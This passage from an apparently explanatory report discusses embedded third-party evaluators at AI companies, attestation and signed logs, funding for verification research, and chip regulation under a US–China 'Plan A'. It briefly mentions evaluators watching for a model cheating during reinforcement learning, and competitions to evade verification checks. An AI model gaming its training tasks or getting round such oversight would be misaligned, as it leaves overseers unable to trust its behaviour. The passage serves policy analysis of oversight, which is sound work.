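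Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. CNA reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to a redaction publicly without revealing what it covers.

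OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Assessors can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved and can't read its internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic used Slack messages to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, and assessors couldn't repeat that exercise at OpenAI without access to its Slack.

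Still, these assessors will see things that no current proof could show. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will be able to test saved versions of the model, read its attempts at tasks and see what the company's monitors recorded. The seed method for proving a training run doesn't work for reinforcement learning, but a person can read the model's attempts and notice cheating, even of a kind that nobody has written a rule against.

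The amount of material seriously limits what human reviewers can check. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The new visits are longer. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

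The publication rules weaken the evidence that reaches the public. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's board committee will receive them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI provides a formal "attestation". An attestation here is a statement by the company, so readers would again have to trust the developer. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can at least say so.

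Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they assess are another reason for caution. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce isn't accepting payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

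| | Attestation and signed logs | Evaluator inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider sees | Agreed facts about every workload on the chips covered | Models, documents and staff within the agreed access |
| What may leak | Totals, timing, labels and sometimes model size | Anything the evaluator reads or remembers, including research methods |
| What it may miss | The purpose of the work, and chips outside the system | Altered or withheld records, and anything the evaluator has no time to read |
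| What the public has to trust | The chips, the checking program and the inspectors | The evaluator's judgement and the company's redactions |

Evaluators remember what they see, and they may later work for a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols. An enclave that releases only "yes" or "no" discloses far less, but it can't detect when it has been given the wrong question.

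The two would be more useful together. If the developer commits to its logs every day, it can't prepare a cleaner set for the evaluator's visit. The evaluator can then ask engineers what the jobs were for and check whether the labels are accurate. This wouldn't require new chips, so a domestic regulator could reasonably try it before asking for a complete proof of how a cluster was used.

### Who would pay to build the technology?

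In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. The Institute for Progress responded that the tools for checking agreements to control that pace are immature. It said that, by optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on them.

The institute proposes a consortium of government, companies and philanthropists to fund prototypes. Access to hardware is a major obstacle, since a rack-scale AI system can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The consortium would provide shared test clusters and offer prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as recognising workloads from sensor readings or making cryptographic proofs faster.

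A larger competition would imitate a real agreement. Each team would get a cluster using less than a megawatt and promise to follow certain rules about its use. Teams could win prizes for breaking the rules without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken them. This would address the main weakness of the experiments so far, in which the same researchers usually invented both the check and the ways to cheat it. The consortium would also build a data centre with the whole system installed, and intelligence agencies would try to defeat the system.

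The institute thinks the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules without this technology. It mainly wants the technology for international agreements, because otherwise governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut data centres down. That is a good reason for a domestic regulator to start with ordinary audits. But legal penalties deter only companies that expect to be caught making false statements, and cheap technical checks would make that more likely.

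Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly, would make verification compulsory. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* sets out its rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, either government could halt the chips at any time.

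The public database would disclose the kind of information that thresholds and delays are meant to protect. Fist and colleagues would let companies decide whether to publish general technical information, and would limit legally required public disclosure to how they manage risks. A government could also collect the sizes of training runs confidentially and publish only whether the runs complied, though outsiders would then have to trust the government's account.

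### Surveillance, cost and control

Astral Codex Ten says Plan A would regulate AI chips much as the United States already regulates addictive medicines, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales. It argues that those rules haven't created the "Orwellian dystopia" that several critics said Plan A would lead to. AI chips should be easier to regulate than medicines, because fewer factories make them and larger companies own them. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules wouldn't cover ordinary laptops or phones. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which would be very hard to do in secret.

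This answer is convincing about chips but less so about the people who use them. A medicines database contains patients' names, and the nearest equivalent in AI is the sample of customers' prompts that a verifier may need for compute accounting. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, which would exempt small companies and universities but not the customers of a large developer. Those customers' prompts would need separate protection, such as checks inside an enclave.

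Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's rules would raise chip prices by a few percent. It says the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 percent a year, a rate that would offset a 5 percent increase in about seven weeks. However, the guess isn't based on a working system, and delays and paperwork may be harder to absorb than a higher price. Astral Codex Ten admits that controls on medicines cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble, including occasional shortages.

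The objection about control is harder to answer. Reports from a chip might embarrass its owner, but someone who can also stop chips remotely could shut down a hospital's AI system or disrupt a rival's economy. The danger is greater under Plan A because either government could give the order alone, and so could anyone who stole the necessary keys. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce rules, for example by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. But if the United States and China both had to agree, a government that was cheating could block an order to stop its own chips.

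A domestic regulator can avoid this dilemma because it can order a company to stop, and take it to court if it refuses. The company's chips therefore need to produce evidence but don't need an off switch. A government that later wanted to add one would have to change the chips' software, which would be hard to do secretly if the developer and an independent laboratory also had to approve each change.
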